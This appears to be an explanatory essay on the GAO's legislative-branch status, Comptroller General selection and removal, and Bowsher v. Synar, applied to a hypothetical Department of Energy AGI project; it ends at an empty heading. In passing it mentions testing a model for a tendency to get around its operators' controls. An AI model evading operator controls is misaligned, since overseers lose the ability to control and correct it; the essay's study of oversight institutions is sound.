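# The Comptroller General's tenure and Bowsher v. Synar: what a legislative agency may do in overseeing a state-run AI project

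## The Government Accountability Office and the oversight of a state-run AI project

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates the United States federal government for Congress. It is a legislative agency, so it belongs to Congress's branch of government and not the President's. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. GAO staff can follow federal money into almost any program, and they do not work for the departments whose programs they examine. This makes the agency an obvious candidate to oversee a state-run AI project, meaning one that the federal government owns or directs, usually with private contractors, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

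Belonging to Congress also limits what the GAO may do. The main limit comes from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. Executing a law means applying it with binding effect, whether by interpreting it, deciding facts under it or enforcing it. Reporting that a laboratory skipped a safety test is plainly different from shutting the laboratory down, but much of the work of overseeing an AI project would fall between the two.

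### What the GAO does

Congress created the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 1921 as the General Accounting Office and renamed it in 2004. Orice Williams Brown has led it since December 30, 2025 as Acting Comptroller General, with all the functions of the office, according to GAO's page *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told a House subcommittee that the agency began by checking payment vouchers and now sets the standards that government auditors follow.

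GAO staff still do financial audits to check whether the government's accounts are right. In program evaluations, they assess whether a program does what Congress paid for, and at what cost. They also investigate fraud and write technology assessments, which describe a new technology and set out policy options. Most of this work reaches Congress as written reports with recommendations, and senior staff then testify about it before committees.

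The GAO's lawyers decide bid protests, which are complaints by companies that a federal agency broke the rules in advertising or awarding a contract. They also give opinions on whether the executive branch has lawfully spent or withheld public money. In September 2026, for example, President Trump announced that he would cancel $810 million for health, education and other programs in the last days of the fiscal year, too late for Congress to vote on the request. The GAO told congressional leaders that this would break a 1974 budget law. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed the opinion as partisan the same day. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the opinion was unlikely to have any practical effect unless the GAO took the administration to court.

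GAO (2025) reported that Congress requires or requests about 95 percent of the agency's work, with more than 600 new requests and mandates in a typical year. About half of the work comes from mandates, which are provisions in legislation that direct the agency to study something. The other half comes from the leaders of committees, and the agency gives requests from the majority and the minority equal weight. This equal treatment could matter a great deal for a project that the President favors, because a senior member of the opposition can ask for an inquiry even when the President's party controls both houses. Congress does not tell the auditors how to do the work or what to conclude.

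The agency had money for about 3,350 full-time posts in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Congress appropriated $812 million, and fees, reimbursements and other income brought the total to $903 million. For 2027 Brown asked for an appropriation of $860 million. Even with that 5.9 percent increase, she expected to fund only 3,210 posts, a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024, because the appropriation had stayed flat while pay and benefits rose. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported in November that the Senate Republicans' draft matched the $860 million, while the version the House Appropriations Committee advanced in May would cut the agency by a quarter.

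With those people, the agency produced 663 reports and other products in fiscal 2026, made 1,173 new recommendations, issued 475 legal decisions and opinions, and testified 47 times. It did work for 93 percent of the full committees of Congress. By its own estimate, GAO's work that year also led to $62.5 billion in financial benefits. These savings come when Congress changes a law or a department changes its practice, since the auditors do neither themselves.

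It is harder to say how much of this staff could examine an advanced AI system. GAO's June organization chart (GAO 2026) lists fifteen audit teams, including one for science and technology assessment, one for information technology and cybersecurity, and one for contracting and national security purchases. The technology assessments that Brown listed for a Senate subcommittee in April include three on generative AI, covering its commercial development, its training methods and data, and its effects on people and the environment. These assessments study the technology in general. A technical audit is an outside examination of a particular AI system and its developer, including tests on the model, training records and security. It requires different skills and a good deal of computing power. GAO is losing staff and would have to hire or contract for both.

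### The three branches and the power to dismiss

The Constitution divides the federal government into three branches. Congress makes the laws and grants the money, the President and the departments under him carry out the laws, and the courts decide disputes. The founders divided it this way because they feared concentrated power. James Madison, arguing for the Constitution, quoted Montesquieu's warning that there can be no liberty where the same people hold both legislative and executive power.

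In practice, which branch an agency belongs to depends largely on who can dismiss its head. A superior with that power seldom has to use it, or even to give an order, because the agency head knows he could lose his post over a decision and has reason to work out in advance what the superior would like. The three judges who first heard the Bowsher case called this a "here-and-now subservience". A rule of for-cause removal, under which an officer may be dismissed only for listed reasons such as neglect of duty, weakens the effect. How much depends on how loosely the people with the power to dismiss may read the list.

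In 1789 the First Congress debated whether the President could remove the Secretary of Foreign Affairs without the Senate's consent. Madison opposed giving Congress any share in the removal of executive officers, except by impeachment. He argued that such a share would mix the two branches and make the President less answerable for what his officers did. His side won. Under the Constitution, Congress can still remove such officers by impeachment, in which the House brings charges and the Senate holds the trial, but only for treason, bribery or other high crimes and misdemeanors.

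Congress and the President can also put pressure on the GAO without dismissing its head. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the House committee's proposed cut shows that its funding is not guaranteed. The President nominates the Comptroller General, and in November 2026 he chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office that has been quarreling with the GAO over withheld money. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reported on December 1 that the nomination had cleared committee and that the Senate was preparing to vote by the end of the year. Both forms of pressure are less targeted than the threat of dismissal, which applies to every decision the Comptroller General makes. A President rarely gets to fill the post, and a budget cut affects the whole staff.

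Under the statute, only Congress can dismiss the Comptroller General. An auditor whom the President cannot easily dismiss is freer to report that the President's departments have broken the law, but the arrangement also gives the White House an argument against such reports. Krawzak (2026) notes in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* that the administration has disregarded the GAO's opinions by arguing that an agency of the legislative branch has no authority over the executive.

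Four earlier Supreme Court cases supply most of the law behind this dispute. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Court struck down a statute that required the President to get the Senate's consent before removing certain postmasters, and so denied Congress a share in the dismissal of executive officers. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Court held that Congress could forbid the President to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, except for listed causes. That holding came before the Court again in Trump v. Slaughter.

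The other two cases deal with what Congress may do through its own appointees or procedures. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Election Commission could gather and publish information but could not enforce the election laws, because leaders of Congress had appointed some of its members. INS v. Chadha (1983) ended the legislative veto, which had let Congress, or part of it, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. The House had used it to overturn the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. Since Chadha, Congress can change anyone's legal rights or duties only if both houses pass a measure and send it to the President.

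### When the government builds the system

When a private company develops an AI system, executive officials can regulate it from the outside. They may do it badly, but they did not build the system and their careers do not depend on its success. In a state-run project, the officials who fund the system, direct its construction and use it would answer to the President, and so would the officials who judge whether it is safe enough. The contractors would depend on the department running the project for their income.

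Each large department in the executive branch has an inspector general, who audits it from within and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. But the President can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once in January 2025. Courts are an uncertain substitute, because judges act only when someone who has suffered an injury brings a case, and few people outside a classified project would know that it had injured them. Congressional committees have the authority to ask hard questions, but their only large staff of trained auditors is at the GAO.

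### An invented example

Suppose Congress passes a law that sets up an AGI project in the Department of Energy. The department is a natural choice because it runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers and has long experience of secret work on nuclear weapons. The GAO's auditors also know it well. The savings they claim for recent years include $5 billion from a faster cleanup of radioactive waste at the department's Savannah River site and $10.1 billion from Congress's cut to the department's lending authority.

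In the example, the Secretary of Energy directs the project and hires two private companies. The first trains the model on the department's computers. The second tests it for such things as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon or a tendency to get around its operators' controls. Much of the work is classified. Under the law, the department may not use the model until the Secretary finds that it has passed the tests. The Secretary then decides whether to use it and for what.

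Everyone with a say in this arrangement has a reason to read ambiguous test results generously. The Secretary has spent several years and a great deal of money on the model, the President wants it, and the company that runs the tests hopes to keep its contract. Members of Congress might well want someone from outside to take part, and they could write the GAO into the law at many points.

Congress could have the GAO's auditors check the project's spending, which is close to what the agency has done since 1921. The auditors could also read the test records and tell a committee whether the second company ran the tests it claimed to have run, or they could test the model themselves. Congress might go further and let the Comptroller General set the passing score, or require the Secretary to get a certificate from the Comptroller General before using the model. It could even let the Comptroller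 General order a halt to training. A worried legislator could find good reasons for each of these provisions, and the GAO's staff might do some of the jobs better than the department would. Their skill does not settle which of these jobs the Constitution allows Congress to give to its own agency.

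## Choosing, keeping and removing the Comptroller General

Section 703 of title 31 of the U.S. Code contains the rules for appointing and removing the Comptroller General. Congress set the term of office and the grounds for removal in 1921, when it created the post, and in 1980 it added a commission to recommend candidates. These rules protect a sitting Comptroller General well, but they do less to protect the choice of the next one, as the fight over the current vacancy has shown, and nothing to protect the agency's budget.

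### The commission and its list

When the post falls vacant, a commission set up by law recommends candidates to the President. Its ten members are the Speaker of the House, the President pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of each of the House and Senate committees that oversee the workings of government. The commission must recommend at least three people, and the President may ask for more names. The President then nominates someone, and the Senate votes on whether to consent.

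A party that controls both houses holds six of the ten seats. When each party controls one house, each holds five. The 1980 law sets no deadline for the list, does not say how many votes a name needs to get onto it, and does not assign anyone to call the first meeting.

It is also unclear how far the list binds the President. An archived GAO page, *How the Comptroller General Is Selected*, and *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide by the National Taxpayers Union and the Project on Government Oversight, both describe him as choosing from the people the commission recommends. But section 703 places a duty only on the commission, which "shall recommend" names. It does not require the President to wait for the list or stay within it. A clause that did might not survive a court challenge, because the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate officers. Presidents Reagan,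 Clinton and Obama, the only three to fill the post under the 1980 law before 2026, all waited for names and then nominated someone the commission's members had put forward.

### A single term of 15 years

A President normally serves eight years at most, so a Comptroller General who completes the 15-year term will spend at least seven years auditing the administrations of Presidents who did not appoint him. Since he cannot be reappointed, he has no reason to court the White House or the leaders of Congress as his term runs out. The law also ties his salary to a fixed grade on the government's executive pay scale, so Congress would have to change the law to punish him through his pay.

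Until 1988 the Comptroller General also had to retire on turning 70. Congress then amended section 703 so that he *may* retire after reaching 70 and completing ten years of service. A President can now nominate someone in their sixties who could still serve the whole term.

The term is a maximum, and a Comptroller General can leave early, so Congress cannot count on having the same auditor throughout a long project. David Walker, who took office in 1998, resigned in March 2008 with more than five years left, which let him choose when the selection process would begin.

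### Removal

Under section 703, Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment. It can also do so by joint resolution, after giving him notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but only for one of five causes:

- permanent disability
- inefficiency
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance, meaning wrongdoing in office
- a felony, or conduct involving moral turpitude (a legal term for seriously immoral behavior such as fraud)

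A Comptroller General whom Congress removes can never hold the post again.

A medical report or a criminal conviction could settle some of these charges, but inefficiency and neglect of duty are largely matters of opinion. In Bowsher, the Supreme Court thought the listed causes broad enough to cover almost any defiance of Congress's wishes. The law does not define the causes or specify which body should hold the hearing and what standard of proof it should use.

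The 1921 Act allowed removal for these causes "and for no other cause and in no other manner" apart from impeachment. When Congress reorganized the title in 1982, its drafters dropped that phrase because they thought the remaining words had the same effect. They may have been right, but a legislator who wants to rule out dismissal by the President alone might prefer the older wording. Presidents have begun to claim a wider power to dismiss officers, and the old phrase leaves less room for argument.

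The joint resolution was a compromise. Early supporters of the office wanted Congress to be able to remove a poor auditor without a long impeachment trial. The bill Congress passed in 1920 therefore let the two houses remove the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Woodrow Wilson vetoed it, writing that he sympathized with its aims but that the power to appoint such an officer carried with it the power to remove him, and that Congress could not take this away. The next Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the President may sign or veto, and Warren Harding signed the Budget and Accounting Act on June 10, 1921.

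This only partly met Wilson's objection that removal belonged to the President. The 1921 Act gave the President a share in the decision, but Congress still had to begin it. The change did make it harder for Congress to remove a Comptroller General whom the President wanted to keep, since it would now need enough votes to override a veto, whereas ordinary majorities in both houses would have been enough under the 1920 bill.

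The table gives the votes for each route when all 435 members of the House and all 100 senators are present and voting.

| Route | House | Senate | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impeachment by the House and conviction by the Senate | 218 | 67 | Treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors |
| Joint resolution that the President signs | 218 | 51 to pass, but 60 in practice | The five causes |
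| Joint resolution passed over the President's veto | 290 | 67 | The five causes |

The figure of 60 comes from the filibuster, the Senate practice of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending debate on most measures takes three fifths of all senators, whether or not they attend. Absences lower the other thresholds. The Vice President can break a tie, so 50 senators would be enough to pass a resolution that the administration supported.

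In the invented example of an AGI project at the Department of Energy, suppose the Comptroller General reports that the Secretary approved the model based on tests that nobody ran, and the President wants him removed. Under Section 703, the President cannot dismiss him alone. The President's allies would need a cause listed in the statute, a hearing, 218 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate. One party seldom holds 60 Senate seats, so they would usually need votes from the other party, whose members would be the most likely to welcome the report.

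The President's role in removal does not protect a Comptroller General in that position, since the President would gladly sign the resolution. The Comptroller General's protection comes from the Senate minority, which can filibuster it. But the filibuster is a Senate rule with no basis in the Constitution. In 2013 a majority of senators ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominations, and a future majority could do the same for a removal resolution, which would then need only 51 votes.

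The President's veto matters when Congress wants to remove the Comptroller General, for example because his auditors embarrassed a project that brings jobs to many states. If the President vetoed the removal resolution, Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. Impeachment would take 72 fewer votes in the House and the same number in the Senate, but members would have to charge the Comptroller General with a high crime or misdemeanor, and issuing a report they disliked would not qualify.

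Eight people have served as Comptroller General, and the last three came through the commission, according to Budget Counsel's *Comptroller General*. Of those three, Charles Bowsher and Gene Dodaro served full terms and David Walker resigned. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, so there is no precedent for how it would conduct a hearing or interpret the word "inefficiency". This may suggest that the office is secure, but the removal power could still have had influence, since a threat of dismissal can work without being carried out.

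### Long vacancies

By law, the Deputy Comptroller General, whom the Senate must also confirm, takes over when the post is empty. If the deputy's post is also vacant, the acting head is a GAO officer or employee whom the Comptroller General has designated. Walker used this power to leave Dodaro in charge in 2008. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, the general statute on acting officials, often lets a President choose who temporarily fills an empty post, but it excludes the GAO, so the end of a term does not by itself give the White House control of the agency.

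An acting head is still weaker than a confirmed one. She has no fixed term, and the removal rules in section 703 cover only the Comptroller General and the deputy. She can lose the post whenever the Senate confirms someone else. If she wants the permanent job, she needs the goodwill of the President, whose departments she audits. The law does not limit how long an acting head can serve.

Filling the post has taken a long time more than once. The first selection under the 1980 law went smoothly. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, reports that the commission met in 1981 and voted to recommend eight candidates to Ronald Reagan, who chose Bowsher from them. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the commission took some time to form, interviewed several candidates and deliberated for months without reaching agreement. The Republicans, who controlled both houses,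 sent Bill Clinton one list and the Democrats sent him another.

Clinton also had his own list. According to Krawzak, Walker's name was on all three lists, though the National Taxpayers Union's guide describes him as coming from the Republican one. The Senate confirmed Walker in late 1998. By then the post had been vacant for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO* (2005).

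The gap after Walker's resignation was longer. The commission started work several months after he left and set up a website with instructions for applicants. Over two years it interviewed about 20 people, but the parties again failed to agree. In 2010 the Democrats, who had a majority of the commission, sent Barack Obama their own list of candidates, and the Republicans then sent theirs. The Republicans strongly objected to one person on the Democrats' list as too partisan. Obama passed over that candidate and nominated Dodaro, a career GAO official who was also on the Democrats' list and had been acting head for more than two years. His term began at the end of 2010.

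Together with the vacancy that opened on December 30, 2025, these gaps have left the GAO without a confirmed head for more than five of the past thirty years. Most of the agency's work continues during a vacancy. But the early stages of an AGI project, when the department would be writing contracts and deciding what to test, could easily fall within such a gap.

### The nomination of Eric Ueland

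Everyone concerned knew when Dodaro's term would end. Before it did, the National Taxpayers Union and its partner published their guide and urged Congress to begin the process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026), published a month after he left, urged Republican senators to make the post a priority because they had only 22 weeks in session before the November election. The commission did not meet during those months, and the Democrats won control of the next Congress, which sits from January 2027.

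Republican leaders then acted within days. Krawzak reported that on the afternoon of Wednesday, November 11, Republican staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee asked some Democratic offices for recommendations by 8 a.m. the next day. That Thursday the committee's chairman, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, announced a hearing for November 19. His notice named every nominee except the one for Comptroller General. President Trump nominated Ueland on November 16.

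Ueland was chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and later ran the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee. Since 2025, though, he has been deputy director for management in the White House budget office, under Russ Vought. No President had previously chosen a top official of that office to lead the GAO, according to Krawzak. If the Senate confirmed him, he would lead auditors who are examining his former colleagues' decisions.

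Paul defended the process by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months". He also said that the parties had sent separate lists to the President the last time, so Democrats should write their own and submit it. Both points are partly true. Democrats held four of the commission's ten seats, and the law did not require them to wait for the majority to act. The parties did send separate lists to Clinton and to Obama, but only after interviewing candidates together and failing to agree, and both Presidents waited for the names. In 2026 the parties held no joint interviews, and Democrats had less than a day to make suggestions.

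Democrats objected that Congress had lost its say in choosing the head of its own agency. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the White House had consulted nobody in Congress and that the commission never met. He also pointed out that each of the three earlier selections had produced a nominee with support from both parties. *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a Senate committee aide also said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process. Walker and Dodaro, the two most recent heads of the agency, went further in a Fortune article with the economics columnist Steve Hanke, arguing that the law requires a joint list from the commission. That is a fair reading of the commission's duty, but it leaves open whether a President breaks the law by nominating someone when the commission has sent him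 nothing.

In an open letter on November 30, 540 former GAO employees made a more practical argument, quoted in Bracken (2026), *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. They wrote that if one party regarded the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", however rigorous the staff's work. This concern is especially strong for a classified AI project, because few members of Congress could check a technical finding themselves, and many would have to judge it by the reputation of the person who signed it.

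At his hearing, Ueland said that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He also said that he was not there "as a plant" and had barely discussed his interest in the post with Vought, according to Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* Peters complained that Ueland, when asked about enforcing the 1974 law against withholding appropriated money, had merely repeated the President's opposition to it. Peters also cited a November GAO report, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit that was unfit for the detention center planned there. He worried about how a political appointee would handle such waste when the White House was behind it.

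Such assurances are hard to weigh because a nominee who meant to protect the administration would give the same ones as a nominee who meant to be independent. After confirmation, nothing short of removal could enforce them. Ueland's supporters could reply that the 15-year term exists to free the Comptroller General from the people who appointed him. Ueland would still be in office long after Trump and Vought had left.

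Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, doubted that the term would be enough. Boggioni reported in *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee* that Tillis called Ueland "an honorable guy" but could not imagine him withstanding pressure from the people who had put him in the job. John Curtis of Utah, another Republican, worried that the nomination was too partisan for a long and independent post.

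Tillis's opposition mattered because Republican leaders planned to confirm Ueland in a single vote with a group of other nominees before the new Congress took over. Tillis announced a hold, which is a senator's notice that he will object to a quick procedure, and said he would not let Ueland through as part of the group. The committee approved the nomination on December 1 by eight votes to seven, along party lines. A day later Tillis said he would keep blocking it, by then emphasizing the process more than Ueland himself. He complained that Trump had bypassed the commission, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reported on December 4 that he later called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms.

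Senate leaders left Ueland out of the group. As of December 5 the nomination was still pending, but John Thune, the majority leader, had acknowledged that finding time for a separate vote would be difficult, according to Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January, the nomination lapses, and Trump would have to submit a nomination to a Senate with a Democratic majority. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has said his party is committed to a bipartisan process. Brown remains in charge until the Senate confirms someone.

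The section 703 commission did not stop Ueland's nomination. One retiring senator slowed it using Senate procedures, and he might not have done so if he had been seeking another term. Confirming a Comptroller General takes only a majority of the senators voting, but a later Congress would need 67 senators to remove him against the President's wishes. If the Senate confirmed Ueland before the end of 2026, he could serve until 2041, so an AGI project that began next year might have the same auditor throughout.

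Congress could fix part of this by statute. It could set a date for the commission's first meeting and name the person who must call it. It could also bar committees from considering a nominee until the list has gone to the President, although the Senate controls its own procedures and could set that rule aside. A law creating an AI project could also reduce the Comptroller General's discretion by specifying which audits the GAO must perform and when it must report. A Comptroller General who didn't want to examine the project would then have to perform a required audit badly, which is easier for Congress to notice than an inquiry that never began.

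### Pressure through the budget

Section 703 does not govern the size of the GAO's annual appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the agency's budget by a quarter for fiscal 2027, after approving a similar cut for fiscal 2026. Its report on the 2026 bill criticized what it called the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", according to MeriTalk. Adriano Espaillat of New York, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the bill, called the cut a knee-jerk reaction to nearly 40 open GAO investigations into whether the White House was illegally withholding money.

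The same House bill included a limit on the agency's powers. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes* lists a vote on striking section 121, titled "Prohibition on GAO Enforcing the Impoundment Control Act". Under that 1974 law, the Comptroller General may sue for the release of withheld money. Other recorded votes that day were on raising the GAO's funding, one of them by taking money from the presidential plane that came from Qatar.

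The cut did not become law. The Senate committee voted 26 to 1 to hold the GAO's funding at its 2025 level, and Congress appropriated $812 million for fiscal 2026, in line with that. The power to sue also survived, since Boggioni still described it as part of the job in November 2026.

An appropriation bill is in some ways easier to use against the Comptroller General than a removal resolution. Both need 218 votes in the House, usually 60 in the Senate, and the President's signature. But supporters of an appropriation bill do not have to allege neglect of duty or hold a hearing, and the bill will often contain things that the other party badly wants. A majority that could never remove the Comptroller General for auditing an AI project might still add a sentence forbidding the GAO to spend money on the audit.

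Congress could make this harder by funding the GAO's audit for several years in the law that sets up the project. A later Congress could still take the money back, but only by passing a law, and the auditors could keep working while Congress debated it.

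## What Bowsher v. Synar decided

A budget law gave the Comptroller General a large new power to set the size of automatic cuts in federal spending. The U.S. Supreme Court took that power away in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the mere existence of the removal clause in section 703 was enough for it to do so. Formally, he only wrote a report. Someone drafting a role for the GAO in an AI project might well use the word "report" too, so the details of his report matter.

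### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

President Reagan signed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act on December 12, 1985. The act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after the three senators behind it, set a maximum deficit of $171.9 billion for fiscal year 1986 and lowered the limit every year until it reached zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the limit, a four-step procedure would bring it down through automatic across-the-board cuts, known as sequestration.

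1. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a legislative agency, each estimated the deficit and worked out the necessary cuts program by program. Where they disagreed, they took the average.
2. The Comptroller General reviewed their joint report and sent his own to the President and Congress. He had to give "due regard" to the two offices' figures and explain any departure from them, but the final judgment was his.
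3. The President had to order the cuts in the Comptroller General's report. The Act barred him from modifying or recalculating any of the figures.
4. Congress had about a month to save the money in some other way. If it did not, the order took effect.

Congress gave the Comptroller General the deciding role because the House thought that OMB favored the President, while CBO worked for Congress. Representative Richard Gephardt wanted neither agency to make the decisions. In *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar*, his testimony to a House committee that July, Bowsher (1986) said that the GAO had not asked for the job.

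### The cuts of 1986

CBO and OMB finished their first joint report, *Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1986* (1986), on January 15, 1986. OMB put the year's deficit at $220.1 billion and CBO put it at $220.9 billion. The average, $220.5 billion, was $48.6 billion over the limit. For 1986 only, the Act capped the cuts at an annual rate of $20 billion. Because the cuts would start on March 1, with seven months of the fiscal year left, the cap came to seven twelfths of that, or $11.7 billion.

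Defense had to bear half of this and all other programs the other half. Some of the savings came from canceling automatic increases, mostly cost-of-living raises in federal pensions, and the Act credited half of the pension savings to defense. Special rules limited the cuts in a few programs, such as Medicare, where payments could fall by at most 1 percent. The offices then divided the savings still needed by the spending still subject to a uniform percentage cut.

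| Millions of dollars | Defense | Other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the required cut | 5,850 | 5,850 |
| Savings from canceled automatic increases | 497 | 542 |
| Savings under special rules | none | 397 |
| Still to find (rounded) | 5,353 | 4,912 |
| Spending open to an equal cut | 109,335 | 114,762 |
| Percentage cut | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Only a small part of the budget could be cut. Social Security, interest on the national debt and the main programs for the poor were exempt, and Reagan had used a one-year power to spare more than $60 billion of military pay.

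Charles Bowsher, the Comptroller General, had six days to review these figures. He kept both percentages in GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986), which he sent to the President and Congress on January 21. He made no economic forecast of his own because any deficit of $191.9 billion or more would trigger the full $11.7 billion cut, and he judged that no forecast he might adopt would put the deficit below that amount.

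Bowsher did overrule the budget offices on several questions about what the law meant. The largest concerned $6.3 billion of unspent Pentagon money, which Congress had allowed the Secretary of Defense to move between accounts. The two offices had left it out of their calculation. He found nothing in the law that exempted it and included it, which canceled another $309 million of defense funds.

The offices had also disagreed about $51.7 million in federal payments toward the interest on bonds of Washington's transit authority. CBO's director thought that a contract already committed the government to pay, so the Act did not allow cuts to the money. OMB's director also wanted to spare it, but it was not among the 46 similar programs that the Act listed as exempt. The averaging rule opened half of the money to cuts, which neither director thought was lawful. Bowsher decided that the commitment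 became binding when Congress appropriated the money, and he removed the cut. He also removed a $9,000 cut to a commission planning the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage, because he read the Act as protecting that kind of leftover money outside the defense budget.

On February 1, Reagan (1986) told Congress that he had ordered cuts consistent with Bowsher's figures. GAO (1986) checked the order in March and found that the sums for each account matched Bowsher's report.

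Bowsher's changes made little difference to the totals in 1986, partly because the Act capped that year's cuts. It set no cap for later years. If the deficit was over the limit in one of those years and Bowsher estimated it at $5 billion more than the budget offices did, the President would have had to cut $5 billion more.

### The lawsuit and the majority's argument

When Reagan signed the Act, he wrote that it was constitutionally defective because the Comptroller General could exercise supervisory authority over the President. Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who had voted against the Act, sued within hours, and eleven other members of Congress later joined him. The National Treasury Employees Union brought a nearly identical suit.

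The union's members could sue in federal court because they had suffered an injury, the loss of a cost-of-living increase under the Act. The Supreme Court relied on that injury and did not decide whether members of Congress could have sued on their own. A company that lost its place in a federal AI project because of the Comptroller General's decision could probably show an injury easily too.

A special three-judge court ruled against the Act on February 7, 1986, and the case went directly to the Supreme Court. On July 7, seven of the nine justices agreed that the Comptroller General could not perform his part in the cuts. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for five of them.

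1. **Congress may not execute the laws.** Once Congress has passed a law, it can control how officials carry it out only by passing another. Burger took this from *INS v. Chadha*.
2. **Congress may not control an officer who executes them.** It cannot give an officer under its control a power that it does not have itself. Otherwise it could execute the law through him.
3. **The power to remove an officer is control over him, even if nobody uses it.** Burger quoted the lower court's remark that an officer must fear the authority that can remove him, and not the one that appointed him. Apart from impeachment, then, Congress can have no direct part in removing an officer who executes the law.
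4. **Congress could remove the Comptroller General.** Section 703 listed broad causes, and Congress could override a veto, so Burger read the clause as allowing removal by Congress alone.
5. **The Comptroller General's report was execution of the law.** He had to interpret the Act to know which calculations it required. He also had to judge facts that affected how it applied, and his conclusions bound the President.

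Burger concluded that Congress had kept control over the execution of its own law, which the Constitution does not permit.

The Act's defenders answered the last step by arguing that the work was essentially mechanical. Bowsher's January report, which Burger did not cite, is good evidence against them. Bowsher could not determine by arithmetic whether the government was already committed to paying interest on a transit bond, or whether leftover Pentagon money counted.

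But the last step is imprecise. GAO auditors interpret statutes and judge facts in almost every report they write. If either counted as execution by itself, the agency could do very little of its ordinary work, and nothing in Burger's opinion suggests that he meant this. He seems to have put most weight on the binding effect, since he wrote that the Comptroller General's "ultimate authority" over the cuts showed that the job was executive. He did not explain whether binding someone other than the President would be enough, or how much interpretation was required.

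Bowsher v. Synar would clearly bar a law that let the Secretary of Energy use an AI model only if the Comptroller General reported that it had passed its tests. The Comptroller General would be interpreting the law's standard and judging the test results, and his answer would bind the Secretary. Calling the answer a report would not save the law, because Congress had also called the Comptroller General's binding decision in Bowsher a report.

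### Whether an unused power is control

Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the removal clause was far too weak to justify striking down a major law. Removal required cause, a hearing and a joint resolution, in which the President has a part, and White expected that a court could review any dismissal. In 65 years, no Comptroller General had even been threatened with removal. White also pointed out that Congress and the President could already pass a law to cut the Comptroller General's salary, shrink his staff or abolish his post. He did not see why a narrower power to dismiss the Comptroller General for cause should disqualify that officer from executing the Act.

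Burger replied that it was open to argument whether the listed causes ruled out dismissal on other grounds. The lawyers defending the Act had also been unwilling to endorse the view that courts could review a dismissal. Above all, he would not let the result rest on the office's history. He wrote that the separation of powers could not depend on a judge's assessment of whether an officer was on good terms with Congress, and that lack of use did not make the impeachment clause meaningless either.

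Some of Burger's evidence was weak. He quoted speeches from 1919 to 1921 by supporters of the office, one of whom said that the clause would give Congress "absolute control of the man's destiny in office". White showed that the speakers were discussing earlier versions of the bill, which, unlike the version Congress enacted, gave the President no part in removal.

Justice John Paul Stevens voted with Burger but also rejected this part of his argument. He noted that the President could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and that everyone regarded the commissioners as independent of the President. Burger did not explain why almost the same words should make the Comptroller General subservient to Congress.

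White and Stevens had the stronger factual argument. The fights over the GAO's appropriation in 2025 and 2026 also support White's view that Congress has more effective ways to put pressure on the agency than removal. But Burger's conclusion does not depend on whether Comptrollers General fear removal. If the Constitution gives Congress no part in dismissing executive officers except by impeachment, then an officer whom Congress can dismiss in another way cannot hold executive power, however independently he behaves. A court can apply that rule by reading the statute. Drafters therefore cannot rely on evidence of the GAO's independence, however strong, to save a law that gives it executive power.

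Even White might well have voted against such a law. He thought Congress could give these calculations to the Comptroller General because the Act left so little choice about policy. If the job had involved a great deal of policy discretion, he wrote, one might argue that Congress had to give it to the President or his subordinates. Dividing $5,353 million by $109,335 million takes no discretion, and the disputes about which accounts to include took only a little. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use takes far more, because it means judging how much risk is acceptable and how far to trust the tests.

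### An agent of Congress making policy

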